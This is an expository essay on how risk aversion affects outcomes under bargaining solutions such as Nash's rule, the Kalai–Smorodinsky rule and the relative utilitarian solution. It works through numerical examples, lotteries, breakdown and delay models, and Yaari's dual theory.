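*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) starts with an arbitrator who must give a single indivisible item to one of two people. Under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, the arbitrator tosses a coin. But if the arbitrator's own preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two allocations. The average can't be higher than both, so for the arbitrator, giving the item directly to at least one of the two people is at least as good as the toss.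 Peitler concludes that neither rule is rational in this sense, and looks for one that is.

He allows a rule to select several agreements as equally good, and imposes six axioms:

- No benefit of randomization: an agreement that the rule selects when lotteries are impossible is still among its selections when they become possible.
- Convexity: when lotteries are possible and the rule selects two agreements, it also selects every lottery between them.
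- Pareto optimality.
- Scale invariance.
- Weak symmetry: if the problem is symmetric, so is the set of selected agreements, though each agreement in it may favour one party.
- Weak contraction independence: removing options doesn't affect which of the remaining ones the rule selects, provided that it could still select something from its earlier choice and that each party's best possible utility stays the same.

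The relative utilitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies all six axioms. For two parties, the proof resembles Nash's. It starts with a problem without lotteries in which the only efficient utility pairs are (1, x) and (x, 1). Weak symmetry requires the rule to select both. Once lotteries are allowed, the first two axioms require it to select every mixture of the two as well, which is the whole segment of the line u₁ + u₂ = 1 + x between them. Any other problem in which each party's best utility is 1 fits inside a region bounded by such a segment and touches the segment somewhere. Weak contraction independence then requires the rule to select exactly the points where it touches, which have the highest sum of utilities. Scale invariance extends the result to problems with other units.

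Many people would say the coin toss is fairer than giving the item to one person outright, but Peitler replies that part of its appeal comes from considerations the theory sets aside. People may value a public toss as a procedure, it is an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from choosing a favourite. His own standard of rationality is also limited. It requires that some von Neumann–Morgenstern preference explain the choice in each problem, but the preference may differ from problem to problem. The preference has to vary because a change in one party's best outcome rescales that party's utility and can alter how the arbitrator ranks two other agreements.

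Peitler notes that full contraction independence is incompatible with his other axioms. De Koster and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't cover the relative utilitarian solution, so the effect of caution under that solution has to be worked out separately.

If two risk-neutral people divide $100, their scaled utilities sum to 1 however they divide it, so all divisions tie, including those that give one person everything. If one of them has square-root utility, the sum is √y + 1 − y, which is largest at y = 0.25. This person gets $25, less than under any of the other three rules. If their utility is instead 1 − e^(−2y), they get $41.93, more than under any of the other three. We can't tell from either figure whether caution helped or hurt, because the risk-neutral case has no single amount to compare it with.

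A slightly risk-averse opponent breaks the tie. Suppose the opponent's scaled utility has a slope of 1.05 up to a share of 0.9 and 0.55 beyond it, so the full $100 gives a utility of 0.945 + 0.055 = 1. The first party is risk neutral, so its utility has a slope of 1 throughout. Moving money to the first party raises the sum of utilities as long as the opponent has more than $90 and lowers it after that, so the first party gets $10.

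Now give the first party square-root utility, which has slope 1/(2√y). The slopes are equal when

1/(2√y) = 1.05, so y ≈ 0.227.

The first party's amount rises from $10 to $22.68, and the opponent's falls from $90 to $77.32. In the same problem, becoming more cautious would lower the first party's amount from $50 to $33.33 under Nash's rule and from $51.22 to $39.87 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

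So the relative utilitarian solution isn't risk sensitive, but it doesn't systematically reward caution either. Suppose the opponent's utility has a slope of 1.9 up to a share of 0.1 and a slope of 0.9 beyond that. A risk-neutral first party then gets $90, while one with square-root utility gets $30.86.

Under the relative utilitarian solution, whether greater caution raises or lowers a party's amount depends on how much it was getting before. This rule compares only the slopes of the scaled utilities, so unlike Nash's rule, it doesn't count a party's existing gain against it. Greater caution makes the scaled curve steeper at the bottom and flatter at the top, because both curves run from 0 to 1. This strengthens the party's claim to the first dollars and weakens its claim to the last. The slope of √y is above 1 for amounts below $25 and below 1 for larger ones. So when someone with square-root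 utility replaces a risk-neutral person, the amount that party gets moves towards $25 from either side, if it moves at all.

Even the familiar result about two people dividing a sum fails under the relative utilitarian solution. Suppose both have the slightly concave utility v = 1.1y − 0.1y², so that each gets $50. Then suppose one is replaced by a more risk-averse person, whose utility is 1.2v until v reaches 0.8 and 0.8 + 0.2v after that. He cares little about money beyond the first $78, so on a scale that ends at 1, each of those first dollars counts for more to him than to his opponent. The relative utilitarian solution gives him $78.30. Nash's rule would still give him $50, because his extra caution concerns only amounts above the old agreement, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give him about $45.

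All three rules are efficient and scale invariant, treat the parties symmetrically and satisfy weak contraction independence. These shared axioms therefore don't determine whether caution is a disadvantage. The rules differ in how they trade one party's gain against the other's.

Actual bargainers could also reach the relative utilitarian solution if they followed the right procedure. Peitler designs a game in which each party proposes an agreement together with a probability for every party. If all proposals are identical, the agreement takes effect. If two parties make different proposals, the proposal with the higher total probability is tested. Each party in turn can accept the proposed agreement or take a gamble that gives it its own favourite outcome with the probability stated for it, and disagreement otherwise. A party will reject the agreement if that probability is above its probability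 equivalent, so proposals with inflated probabilities fail. In equilibrium, the parties settle on an agreement with the highest sum of probability equivalents among all those available, provided that one of these makes everyone better off than disagreement. The design assumes that the parties know each other's utilities, although the arbitrator need not.

### Three or more parties

With two parties, a loss for the cautious one is a gain for the opponent, but with three or more, someone else may lose as well. *Risk sensitivity in bargaining with more than two participants* (Nielsen, 1984) examines this possibility for agreements without risk, under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

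When the parties divide a single sum of money, Nash's rule spreads the benefit of one party's caution among all the opponents. At the solution everyone is equally bold. If a less bold person replaces one of the parties, he must receive less and the others more until all are equally bold again. The others' boldness must fall by the same amount, which happens only if each of them receives more. For example, three risk-neutral people would get $33.33 each out of $100. If one has square-root utility instead, he gets $20 and the others get $40 each.

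Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the cautious person in this example gets only $17.16 and the others get $41.42 each. With a single opponent, the same person gets more under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule than under Nash's, so which rule gives the cautious person more can depend on the number of parties as well as the shape of the utility function.

When two parties to a negotiation share an interest, one party's caution can hurt the other. Suppose an employer negotiates a single wage with two unions, and all three parties are risk neutral. Let x be the wage on a scale from the lowest possible to the highest. The employer's utility is 1 − x and each union's is x. Nash's rule maximises x · x · (1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. If one union has utility √x instead, the rule maximises √x · x · (1 − x), and x falls to 0.6. The other union's utility falls from 0.67 to 0.6, even though it is no more cautious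 than before, while the employer's rises from 0.33 to 0.4.

One party's greater caution can't hurt an opponent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, if we take its version for several parties to choose the highest fraction t of their best outcomes that all of them can reach together. When one party becomes more cautious, its scaled utility from the old agreement stays the same or rises, and everyone else's stays the same. All the parties can therefore still reach at least t, so no opponent ends up with a smaller fraction. In the wage example, t is one half both before and after the change, and the other union loses nothing. Lahiri (1988), in *Risk Sensitivity in Bargaining and A Monotone Solution to Nashs bargaining Problem*, reports that greater caution also hurts the cautious party and benefits every opponent under his own rule, which takes account of changes in the disagreement point.

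## When does caution cost nothing, or bring more?

The theorem about Nash's rule covers agreements without lotteries. If an agreement can itself be a gamble, greater caution may hurt a party, make no difference or win it better terms. Roth and Rothblum worked out when each happens, for problems in which the outcome of failed talks is certain. The effect depends on whether the gamble could leave the cautious party worse off than no agreement would.

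### Agreements that are lotteries

Suppose two parties can carry out project A or project B together, but not both. Party 1 profits from A and gets nothing from B or if talks fail. Party 2 earns $100 from B and nothing if talks fail. They can't pay each other, but they can agree on a lottery that selects A with probability p and B otherwise.

Set party 1's utility to 1 for A, so that its expected utility is p. Set party 2's utility to 1 for B and 0 for disagreement, and let c be its utility for A. Party 2's expected utility is then

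p·c + (1 − p) = 1 − p(1 − c),

and Nash's rule maximises p·[1 − p(1 − c)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = 1/(2(1 − c)),

or p = 1 if c is one half or more.

Risk aversion affects this formula only through c, party 2's utility from A. If someone more risk averse replaces party 2, and the utilities of disagreement and B stay at 0 and 1, the new party's utility is a concave function of the old party's. It is higher than the old utility between 0 and 1 and lower outside that range. So c rises if A is better than disagreement but worse than B, and falls if A is worse than disagreement. If A and disagreement are equally good, c stays at 0.

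The table compares a risk-neutral party 2 with a cautious one whose utility is 0.5 for a gain of $25, 1 for a gain of $100 and −3 for a loss of $100.

| What A brings party 2 | c, risk-neutral | c, cautious | Chance of A, risk-neutral | Chance of A, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains $25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 100% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Loses $100 | −1 | −3 | 25% | 12.5% |

Caution deprives party 2 of any chance of its preferred project if A brings $25, but halves the chance of a loss if A brings one. Roth and Rothblum explain the second result as compensation, since a more risk-averse person needs better terms before accepting a gamble that could leave him worse off than disagreement. Here a risk-neutral party 2 would reject any lottery with more than a 50% chance of A, and a cautious party 2 would reject any with more than a 25% chance. Nash's rule sets the chance of A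 at half the highest that party 2 would accept.

Party 1's attitude to risk does not affect any of these figures. Party 1 can receive only two payoffs, and the lower one equals its disagreement payoff, so its utility is p however cautious it is.

The same reasoning explains a result that Volij and Winter find striking. When two people who enjoy risk divide a dollar under Nash's rule, they toss a coin for all of it, no matter how much each enjoys risk. The loser gets nothing, just as both would if they failed to agree.

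Caution becomes an advantage in the coin-toss problem if failed talks leave both people with something. Suppose they must decide who gets an indivisible $100, and each gets $20 if they can't agree. One is risk neutral and the other has square-root utility. On a scale where losing is 0 and winning is 1, disagreement is worth 0.2 to the first and 0.447 to the second. If q is the risk-neutral person's chance of winning, Nash's rule maximises

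(q − 0.2)(1 − q − 0.447),

which gives q = 0.376. The cautious person wins with a probability of 62%, because for him losing the toss means giving up a sure $20 that he values highly. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same answer here. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) describes this as the prediction of all standard bargaining solutions when the parties know each other's preferences.

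### When failed talks are the gamble

A court case, a strike or a war can make the disagreement outcome uncertain. Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990) extended the theory to problems where both the agreement and the disagreement outcome are risky in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*. Li, Sun and colleagues point out in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty* that the standard result, that caution is a disadvantage, can fail there too. If only the disagreement outcome is risky, though, caution is still a disadvantage, and often a larger one.

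Suppose two people are dividing $100 and will go to court if they can't agree. Each has an even chance of winning the case, and the winner keeps $80 after costs. The court case is worth $40 to a risk-neutral person and only $20 to someone with square-root utility. Two risk-neutral people would settle at $50 each under Nash's rule. If one has square-root utility instead, the rule maximises

(√y − 0.447)(0.6 − y),

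where y is that person's fraction of the $100, and he gets $38.50.

Almost all of this loss comes from the uncertainty of the court case. If each person were sure to get $40 when talks failed, the one with square-root utility would get $49.74, only 26 cents less than a risk-neutral person would get in the same position. The talks would then concern only the remaining $20, and the square-root curve is nearly straight over such a small range.

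Greater caution lowers a bargainer's boldness even when the disagreement outcome is certain, so the direction of caution's effect never changes. A risky disagreement outcome lowers boldness further, because the more cautious person thinks worse of that outcome and so has a larger gain from agreement to lose.

An insurance agreement removes a risk that the client would otherwise bear. Suppose a client with $100 and a 10% chance of losing all of it negotiates with a risk-neutral insurer. Full insurance costs the insurer $10 on average. Under Nash's rule, a client with square-root utility pays a premium of $14.53, and a more risk-averse client with utility y^(1/4) pays $22.57. The insurer's average profit is $4.53 from the first client and $12.57 from the second, for the same coverage.

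Richard Kihlstrom and Roth proved in 1982 that a risk-neutral insurer always benefits when its client becomes more risk averse. Li and colleagues show that the result holds for a risk-averse insurer too, as long as both parties' utility functions belong to a particular family. This extension is less obvious because a risk-averse insurer shares the risk instead of removing it, so the client's caution also makes the contract less valuable to the client. Their proof shows that caution reduces the value of remaining uninsured by more.

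### Bargaining power and the size of the surplus

Business partners, or a firm and its manager, often have to agree on how to divide income before anyone knows how much there will be. Greater caution then changes both the value of the agreement and how the parties divide that value. Li and colleagues separate the two effects.

Their method uses utility functions for which each party's risk tolerance, the inverse of the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, is linear in income, with the same slope for both. When two such people share a risk efficiently, their certainty equivalents add up to the same total, whichever of them the terms favour. Bargaining over a risky income then amounts to dividing a sure sum. The surplus is that total minus the certainty equivalents of what each would have without an agreement.

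If one party becomes more cautious and the surplus stays the same, the opponent gains, as in the standard theorem. Li and colleagues call this the bargaining power effect. But the surplus may grow or shrink, and if it shrinks enough, the opponent can end up worse off despite his stronger position.

The condition for a smaller surplus is simple when incomes are normally distributed and both parties have exponential utility, with constant Arrow–Pratt coefficients r₁ and r₂. Let σ² be the variance of the joint income, and σ₂² the variance of what party 2 would get if talks failed. A small increase in r₂ changes the surplus at the rate

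½·[σ₂² − (r₁/(r₁ + r₂))²·σ²].

Under efficient sharing, party 2 bears a fraction r₁/(r₁ + r₂) of the joint risk, so the second term in the brackets is the variance of party 2's income under the agreement. Greater caution by party 2 therefore shrinks the surplus exactly when party 2 bears more risk with an agreement than without one. This is most likely when the joint income is very uncertain, party 2's alternative is safe, and party 2 is much less cautious than party 1 and so bears most of the risk.

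In one example, a joint venture has an expected income of $100, and both parties get nothing if they don't agree. Each has a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 per dollar. If the income is certain, each gets $50, and doubling party 2's coefficient raises party 1's amount to $54.92. If the income has a standard deviation of $100, the agreement is worth $75 in total, or $37.50 to each party. Doubling party 2's coefficient then reduces the total to $66.67, of which party 1 gets $35.69 and party 2 gets $30.97.

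Party 2's caution hurts party 1 without helping party 2. The new contract gives party 2 a third of the risk instead of half and lowers its expected income from $50 to $42.08. Even with its original, lower risk aversion, party 2 would value these terms at only $36.53, less than the $37.50 it had before. Both parties can lose when the income is risky, whereas one party's loss is the other's gain when they divide a sure sum.

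Pay negotiations can go either way for the same reason. In another model from Li and colleagues, a risk-neutral firm bargains with a worker over a fixed salary and a share of output. Output equals the worker's effort plus random noise with variance σ², and effort e costs the worker e²/2. If r is the worker's Arrow–Pratt coefficient, the best share of output to pay is 1/(1 + rσ²) and the surplus is

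1/(2(1 + rσ²)).

A more cautious worker is more expensive to motivate with uncertain pay. A firm that could dictate the contract would keep the whole surplus, so it would always prefer a less cautious worker. But when the firm has to bargain, caution also weakens the worker's position, which benefits the firm. Without noise, the firm's payoff under Nash's rule rises from 0.25 with a risk-neutral worker to about 0.265 when r = 1. With a noise variance of 1, the same change in r lowers the payoff from 0.25 to about 0.129. With moderate noise, the payoff first rises and then falls as the worker becomes more cautious.

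### The party who bears all the risk

In many contracts one party gets a fixed payment and the other, the residual claimant, gets whatever remains. A shop owner who pays a supplier in advance is a residual claimant. White, in *Prudence in Bargaining*, finds that risk in the remainder typically increases what a risk-averse residual claimant receives on average, sometimes by enough to make him better off than he would be with a certain income.

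The explanation again involves boldness. Adding a small risk with mean zero and variance s² to the claimant's income changes expected utility by about ½s²·u″. This is negative for a risk-averse person, so the gain from agreement shrinks. Expected marginal utility changes by about ½s²·u‴. If u‴ is positive, an extra dollar becomes more valuable, because it helps most when the outcome is bad. Both changes then raise the claimant's boldness.

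Economists call the ratio −u‴/u″ prudence. In other settings it measures how much more a person saves when future income becomes uncertain, and White draws a close analogy between the two. Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, give White's exact condition for a small risk to raise the claimant's average receipts:

−u‴/u″ > −u′/u.

The right-hand side is minus the claimant's boldness, which is negative. Anyone whose prudence is zero or positive therefore meets the condition.

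To see how much this can matter, let a claimant with square-root utility bargain with a risk-neutral person who gets a fixed payment F. If the total is $100 for certain, the claimant gets $33.33. Suppose instead that the total is either $60 or $140, with equal chances. Nash's rule now maximises

F · ½[√(60 − F) + √(140 − F)],

which gives F = $52.23. The claimant ends up with either $7.77 or $87.77, an average of $47.77. He finds this gamble as good as a sure $36.94, so the risk has made him better off by $3.61 in spite of his dislike of it.

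For a small risk to make the claimant better off, a stricter condition must hold. His prudence minus his Arrow–Pratt coefficient must be at least as large as the other party's boldness plus that party's Arrow–Pratt coefficient. If both have power utility functions such as √y, this means that the claimant would have received no more than half of a riskless total, which makes him at least as cautious as the other party. The condition requires the claimant's risk aversion to fall as he gets richer, so a claimant with exponential utility, whose prudence equals his Arrow–Pratt coefficient, never meets it. *Change in risk and bargaining game* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2012) finds that decreasing risk aversion often also determines whether one party benefits when the other's prospects become riskier.

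These results do not imply that a claimant gains by being more cautious. White compares the same person with and without a risk, whereas the theorem about Nash's rule compares two people in the same situation. Embrey and colleagues, who also tested White's predictions in the laboratory, stress this difference and add that, for any given distribution of the total, a more risk-averse claimant still gets less because disagreement is the worst outcome he could face.

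In the example, caution lowers the claimant's average payoff from $50 to $47.77. With other distributions, it can raise the average. If the total is $52 or $148 with equal chances, a risk-neutral claimant still averages $50, while one with square-root utility averages $53.36. The other party's fixed payment falls from $50 to $46.64.

This is because a fixed payment of $50 would leave the claimant with only $2 in the bad case. With square-root utility, an extra dollar would then raise his expected gain at a rate of 3.6% per dollar, compared with 2% for a risk-neutral claimant, so the risk-averse claimant is bolder. Caution can thus be an advantage even though neither outcome is worse than disagreement. Roth and Rothblum's results don't rule this out, because their bargainers can choose among lotteries over sure outcomes, whereas a contract with a fixed payment leaves all the risk with one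 party.

### More cautious about almost everything

The standard result is also fragile when the agreement is certain. Rausser and Simon compare two bargainers. The first is more risk averse than the second about nearly all gambles, but less risk averse about gambles that include a breakdown of talks or an agreement barely better than a breakdown. The first can be the tougher bargainer.

Suppose Finn and Gita each bargain separately with a risk-neutral opponent over how to divide $100. If y is the fraction a person receives, Finn's utility rises with a slope of 6 to 0.3 at y = 0.05, then linearly to 1 at y = 1. Gita's utility is 1 − (1 − y)^1.2, which is slightly concave throughout. For any gamble whose prizes all lie between $5 and $100, Finn is risk neutral and Gita is risk averse.

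| | Finn | Gita |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount as good as a coin flip between $5 and $100 | $52.50 | $46.68 |
| Sure amount as good as a coin flip between $0 and $100 | $32.14 | $43.88 |
| Amount under Nash's rule | $32.14 | $48.16 |
| Amount under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | $42.42 | $46.84 |

Gita gets more than Finn under both rules. Finn badly wants some agreement, since the first $5 gives him 30% of the utility of the whole $100, but he isn't very eager to improve its terms. At an even split, another dollar would add 1.2% to his utility gain, 1.8% to Gita's and 2% to the opponent's.

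A weakness like Finn's can be far more extreme. Someone who gets 95% of his utility from the first $5, and the rest evenly from the other $95, receives $5 from a risk-neutral opponent under either rule. If he gets 99% of it from the first dollar, he receives one dollar. Yet he is risk neutral about every gamble among larger amounts, and most tests of his risk attitudes would show no caution.

Rausser and Simon prove that for almost any bargainer and any sufficiently small positive share of the total, there is someone who is more averse to all gambles above that share but gets more against every opponent, under both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Such cases therefore don't require special utility functions. If the share is exactly zero, the comparison covers every gamble, so the standard theorem applies and the more risk-averse person gets less.

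They suggest two interpretations of this sudden reversal. If "more averse to almost all risks" is nearly the same as "more averse to all risks", economists have given the standard theorem too much weight. Alternatively, the risk of ending up with no agreement may differ in kind from the risk of getting one agreement rather than another. The second interpretation fits the two rules better. Both measure a party's utility relative to disagreement, so the few gambles that the weaker comparison leaves out matter most. Someone who avoids volatile investments but would lose little if talks failed may therefore be a tougher bargainer than an investor who takes large risks but badly needs a deal.

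## If the thing divided is certain, what has risk to do with it?

When two risk-averse people divide $100 under Nash's rule, they could agree on a lottery, but a sure division suits them both better, so the rule selects one. Yet their attitudes to risk still help determine how much each gets. Volij and Winter find this hard to interpret, especially because two people who enjoy risk toss a coin for the whole sum, no matter how much each enjoys it.

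Risk may matter because talks can fail, which makes the negotiation itself risky. Another explanation is that the utility curve also measures how quickly extra money loses its value, and that a party loses out because of this rather than a dislike of chance. Which explanation is right depends on what pushes the parties to settle.

### Who should give way?

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a version of the first explanation in 1930, twenty years before Nash's paper. Suppose a person with square-root utility demands $50 of the $100, and a risk-neutral opponent offers him $30. Each can accept the other's terms or insist on his own, and insisting may end the talks. Zeuthen asked how large a chance of failure each would tolerate.

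The cautious person's utility is 0.707 from his own proposal and 0.548 from the opponent's. If p is the chance of failure, insisting is worthwhile for him as long as

(1 − p)·0.707 ≥ 0.548,

which allows a p of up to 22.5%. The opponent gets 0.7 from his own proposal and 0.5 from the cautious person's, so he would run a risk of up to 28.6%. Zeuthen's rule is that the party with the lower limit gives way, by enough to make the other party's limit the lower one. In whole dollars, the cautious person must come down to $36. The opponent then has to raise his offer, but only to $31.

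John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that such concessions lead to the Nash solution. Let x be the first party's proposal and y the second's, with both utilities set to zero at disagreement. The first party's limit is 1 − u₁(y)/u₁(x) and the second's is 1 − u₂(x)/u₂(y). The first party's limit is the lower one exactly when

u₁(y)·u₂(y) > u₁(x)·u₂(x).

The party whose proposal has the smaller Nash product therefore concedes, and its new proposal must have a larger product than the other party's. The products rise until the parties agree on the division with the largest product, which in this example gives the cautious person $33.33.

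When two proposals are almost the same, a party's limit is roughly its boldness multiplied by the difference between them. Boldness therefore also measures risk-taking, as the chance of failure that a party will accept in return for one more dollar. At $50, that chance is about 2% for a risk-neutral person and about 1% for someone with square-root utility.

Ariel Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson used the same idea in 1992 to define the Nash solution without utility numbers. In Volij and Winter's description, an agreement is a Nash solution if, whenever one party would risk a breakdown to replace it with a different one, the other party would take the same risk to keep it. At the $33.33 agreement, the risk-neutral opponent would accept up to a 4.8% chance of breakdown to push the cautious person down to $30, and the cautious person would accept up to a 5.1% chance to prevent that.

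However, Zeuthen's rule is an assumption about behaviour. The party with the lower limit might still insist if he expected the other to give in first, and the argument leaves open how likely insisting is to end the talks.

### A small chance of breakdown

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky study negotiations with explicit rules. In one of their two models, one party proposes an agreement and the other accepts or refuses. After each refusal, the talks break down with fixed probability q, and both parties get their disagreement outcome. Otherwise, the party that refused makes the next proposal. There is no deadline, and delay does not in itself make an agreement less valuable.

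The model has one equilibrium in which neither party could do better by changing its behaviour at any stage, including stages the talks never reach. In it, the first party always proposes the division x, and the second always proposes y. Deriving the link with Nash's rule takes five steps, again with utilities set to zero at disagreement.

1. A party that refuses gets to make its own proposal with probability 1 − q. It therefore accepts anything worth at least 1 − q times the utility of its own proposal.
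2. The proposer has no reason to offer more than that. Hence u₂(x) = (1 − q)·u₂(y) and u₁(y) = (1 − q)·u₁(x).
3. Multiply the first equation by u₁(x). The right-hand side becomes (1 − q)·u₁(x)·u₂(y), which by the second equation is u₁(y)·u₂(y). So x and y have the same Nash product.
4. As one moves money from one party to the other, the Nash product rises to a single peak and then falls. Two different divisions with the same product must lie on opposite sides of the peak.
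5. As q shrinks towards zero, step 2 forces x and y together. Since the peak is always between them, both converge on it.

The table shows what a person with square-root utility gets when bargaining over $100 with a risk-neutral opponent.

| Chance of breakdown after a refusal | If the cautious person proposes first | If the opponent proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $36.90 | $29.89 |
| 1% | $33.67 | $33.00 |
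| 0.1% | $33.37 | $33.30 |

With a 1% chance of breakdown, the two proposals differ by 67 cents, which is what each party would pay at the Nash solution to insure its share against a 1% chance of losing it all. A responder who accepts at once gives up that premium.

In equilibrium the responder accepts the first proposal, so the talks never break down. The agreement is certain, but the parties' attitudes to the risk of breakdown after a refusal still determine its terms. The effect of caution remains even when that risk is tiny. Halving q, the probability of breakdown after a refusal, roughly halves what each party would give up to avoid the risk, so their relative positions don't change.

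### When delay is the only cost

In the other model, which Rubinstein introduced in 1982, the talks can't break down, but both parties prefer an early agreement to a late one. Each period of waiting multiplies a party's utility by a discount factor δ, a number slightly below 1. The equations in step 2 stay the same except that δ replaces 1 − q. So if both parties have the same discount factor and the periods are very short, the outcome is again the division that maximises the product of utilities.

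But when every proposal is a sure division and bargaining can't break down, the game contains no gamble. These utilities then describe how much money a party would give up to avoid waiting, rather than how the party feels about risk. With δ = 0.99, someone with linear utility would accept as little as $99 now instead of $100 next period. Someone with square-root utility would accept as little as $98.01, because √0.9801 = 0.99, and so behaves exactly like a person with linear utility who is about twice as impatient.

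The split depends only on this impatience. When both parties have linear utility and the time between offers is very short, the first party's share is

r₂/(r₁ + r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two parties' discount rates, the rates at which their utility falls with delay. Someone with utility y^a behaves as though his rate were r/a. Against an equally patient opponent with linear utility, the formula gives him a/(1 + a), the same as under Nash's rule. If his own discount rate were half the opponent's, the person with square-root utility would get $50.

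Binmore and colleagues conclude that the Nash solution must use a suitable disagreement point and utilities that reflect the parties' incentive to settle. The utility function should come from their choices among gambles if they fear a breakdown, and from their choices between earlier and later payments if they only dislike waiting. The theorem about risk aversion therefore doesn't predict a smaller share in the delay model for someone who hates gambling but doesn't mind waiting.

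### Does caution always cost in Rubinstein's game?

Roth (1985), in *A Note on Risk Aversion in a Perfect Equilibrium Model of Bargaining*, found that greater risk aversion lowers a bargainer's share in Rubinstein's game, and in 1989 he related the result more closely to the one about Nash's rule. The central step is short. Suppose a party with utility v is about to refuse an offer in the hope of getting x next period. Refusing is worth δ·v(x). For a more cautious successor with utility φ(v), where φ is concave and φ(0) = 0,

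φ(δ·v(x)) ≥ δ·φ(v(x)).

The successor will therefore also accept an offer that was just good enough for the predecessor, and he may accept less. The opponent can take advantage of this at every stage.

According to Volij and Winter, Roth argues that bargainers face "strategic risk" because neither knows what the other will do, so each attaches some probability to the talks ending without agreement. Volij and Winter object that these probabilities are not part of the model. Their objection seems right for the delay game, in which each party knows how the other will respond and they agree at once. It is weaker for the breakdown game, where the rules include the risk.

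Kohlscheen and O'Connell (2008), in *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game*, present what they regard as a counterexample to Roth. Scaled up to $100, it concerns a person with an income of $95 per period who bargains over a further $100 with a risk-neutral opponent. The opponent has no other income and makes the first proposal. Both have a discount rate of 1%. The person's utility is proportional to

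(c − γ)^(1−γ),

where c is his total income in hundreds of dollars and γ is between 0 and 0.95. A higher γ makes him more risk averse over the incomes he might have. Yet his share of the $100 rises from about $2 when γ is zero to about $4.30 when it is 0.95.

His share is tiny throughout because waiting, in their equations, discounts the utility of his $95 income as well as the utility of the extra money. It grows with γ because γ also affects how he regards failure. Endless delay has a utility of zero, so to him it is as bad as an income of γ. That is nothing when γ is 0, but $90 when γ is 0.9, which is much closer to the $95 he has anyway. The higher γ makes him bolder, because at a total income of $97, another dollar increases his utility gain over endless delay by 1.34% when γ is 0.9, compared with 1.03% when γ is 0.

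Kohlscheen and O'Connell trace the conflict to Roth's requirement that utility be zero at zero both before and after the change, and conclude that his proof is less general than it appears. But their cautious person isn't more risk averse in the standard sense once endless delay counts as an outcome. He resembles Gita in the previous section, who disliked most gambles more than Finn did but was less afraid of failure. The example therefore leaves the theorem intact, but it shows that measuring someone's risk aversion only over the amounts he might receive can give the wrong prediction.

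Kohlscheen and O'Connell also point out a limit of power functions such as √y. These functions have a coefficient of relative risk aversion (the Arrow–Pratt coefficient multiplied by income) below 1, but most empirical estimates, they say, are above 1. With a coefficient of 2, utility is −1/y. Multiplying this negative number by 0.99 brings it closer to zero, so delay would look like an improvement. Utility is also minus infinity at y = 0, which leaves Nash's rule without a disagreement point.

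Both difficulties go away if utility depends on total wealth and is measured from the disagreement outcome. A person with relative risk aversion of 2 and $10 of other wealth would then get $23.17 from a risk-neutral opponent under Nash's rule. With $1,000 of other wealth he would get $48.81, because his utility curve is almost straight between $1,000 and $1,100.

### Yaari's dual theory

Under expected utility, a person whose utility for money is linear must be risk neutral, and one whose utility is curved must be risk averse or risk loving. Because the same curve describes both attitude to risk and the value of additional money, expected utility alone can't settle whether Nash's rule penalises dislike of chance or the declining value of money. Volij and Winter separate the two with Menahem Yaari's 1987 dual theory, in which utility is linear in money and attitudes to risk are represented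 by weighting probabilities nonlinearly.

Under this theory, a person has a function g that converts probabilities into weights, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. To find the value of a gamble, go through the money dollar by dollar, find the chance of winning at least that much, apply g to it and add up the results. If r is the fraction of the $100 won, the value is

∫₀¹ g(P(r > t)) dt.

A coin flip for $100 is worth $25 to someone with g(p) = p², since g(0.5) = 0.25. He is as reluctant to take that gamble as someone with square-root utility, but he values the second $50 as much as the first. A flip between $50 and $100 is worth $62.50 to him, because the first $50 is certain and counts in full, while the other $50 depends on the flip and counts for only a quarter of its value.

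A person who follows the dual theory is risk averse if g is convex, as p² is, and more risk averse if g is more convex. Preferences among sure amounts do not show how convex g is.

Nash's rule then gives two risk-averse people $50 each, however averse either of them is. A convex g never lies above the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so neither party values a lottery at more than its average payout, and the two average payouts add up to at most $100. Any pair of utilities available from a lottery is therefore also available from a sure division, and the feasible set is the same triangle whatever the two functions are. This removes the puzzle, because attitudes to risk no longer affect an agreement that involves no risk.

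For risk-loving parties, whose g is concave, the efficient agreements are lotteries for the whole $100, and attitudes to chance do matter. Suppose one party has g(p) = √p and the other is risk neutral. If p is the first party's chance of winning, Nash's rule maximises

√p · (1 − p),

which gives p = 1/3. With g(p) = p^(1/4), the chance falls to 20%. This is the calculation for square-root and fourth-root utility again, except that the parties now divide probability instead of dollars.

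| Theory of choice | A party becomes more risk averse, and both are risk averse | A party becomes more risk loving, and both are risk loving |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | That party usually gets less money | Each still has an even chance of the whole sum |
| Yaari's dual theory | Each still gets half | That party's chance of the whole sum usually falls |

Volij and Winter attribute both losses to what they call the rule's "equality mindedness". A party that gets more utility from any given lottery or sum has to give some of it up. But utility levels can't be the whole explanation, because the outcome under Nash's rule doesn't depend on the units of utility. The party loses because its boldness is lower, whether measured per dollar or per percentage point of the chance of winning, and a party can have lower boldness without disliking chance.

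### Breakdown under the dual theory

Whether risk aversion hurts a party in bargaining can depend on the game. In the delay game, the equations for two risk-averse parties who follow the dual theory involve only money and discount factors, so greater risk aversion again has no effect. In the breakdown game, Volij and Winter find that greater risk aversion lowers a party's share.

For example, if g(p) = p² and refusing carries a chance q of breakdown, this person values a proposal that he would make next round at (1 − q)² of its amount. With q at 1%, he would accept $98.01 in place of a 99% chance of $100, just as someone with square-root utility would. The two behave identically throughout the game, so against a risk-neutral opponent each gets about $33.33 when q is small. Nash's rule, applied to the dual-theory utilities, would give the first person $50.

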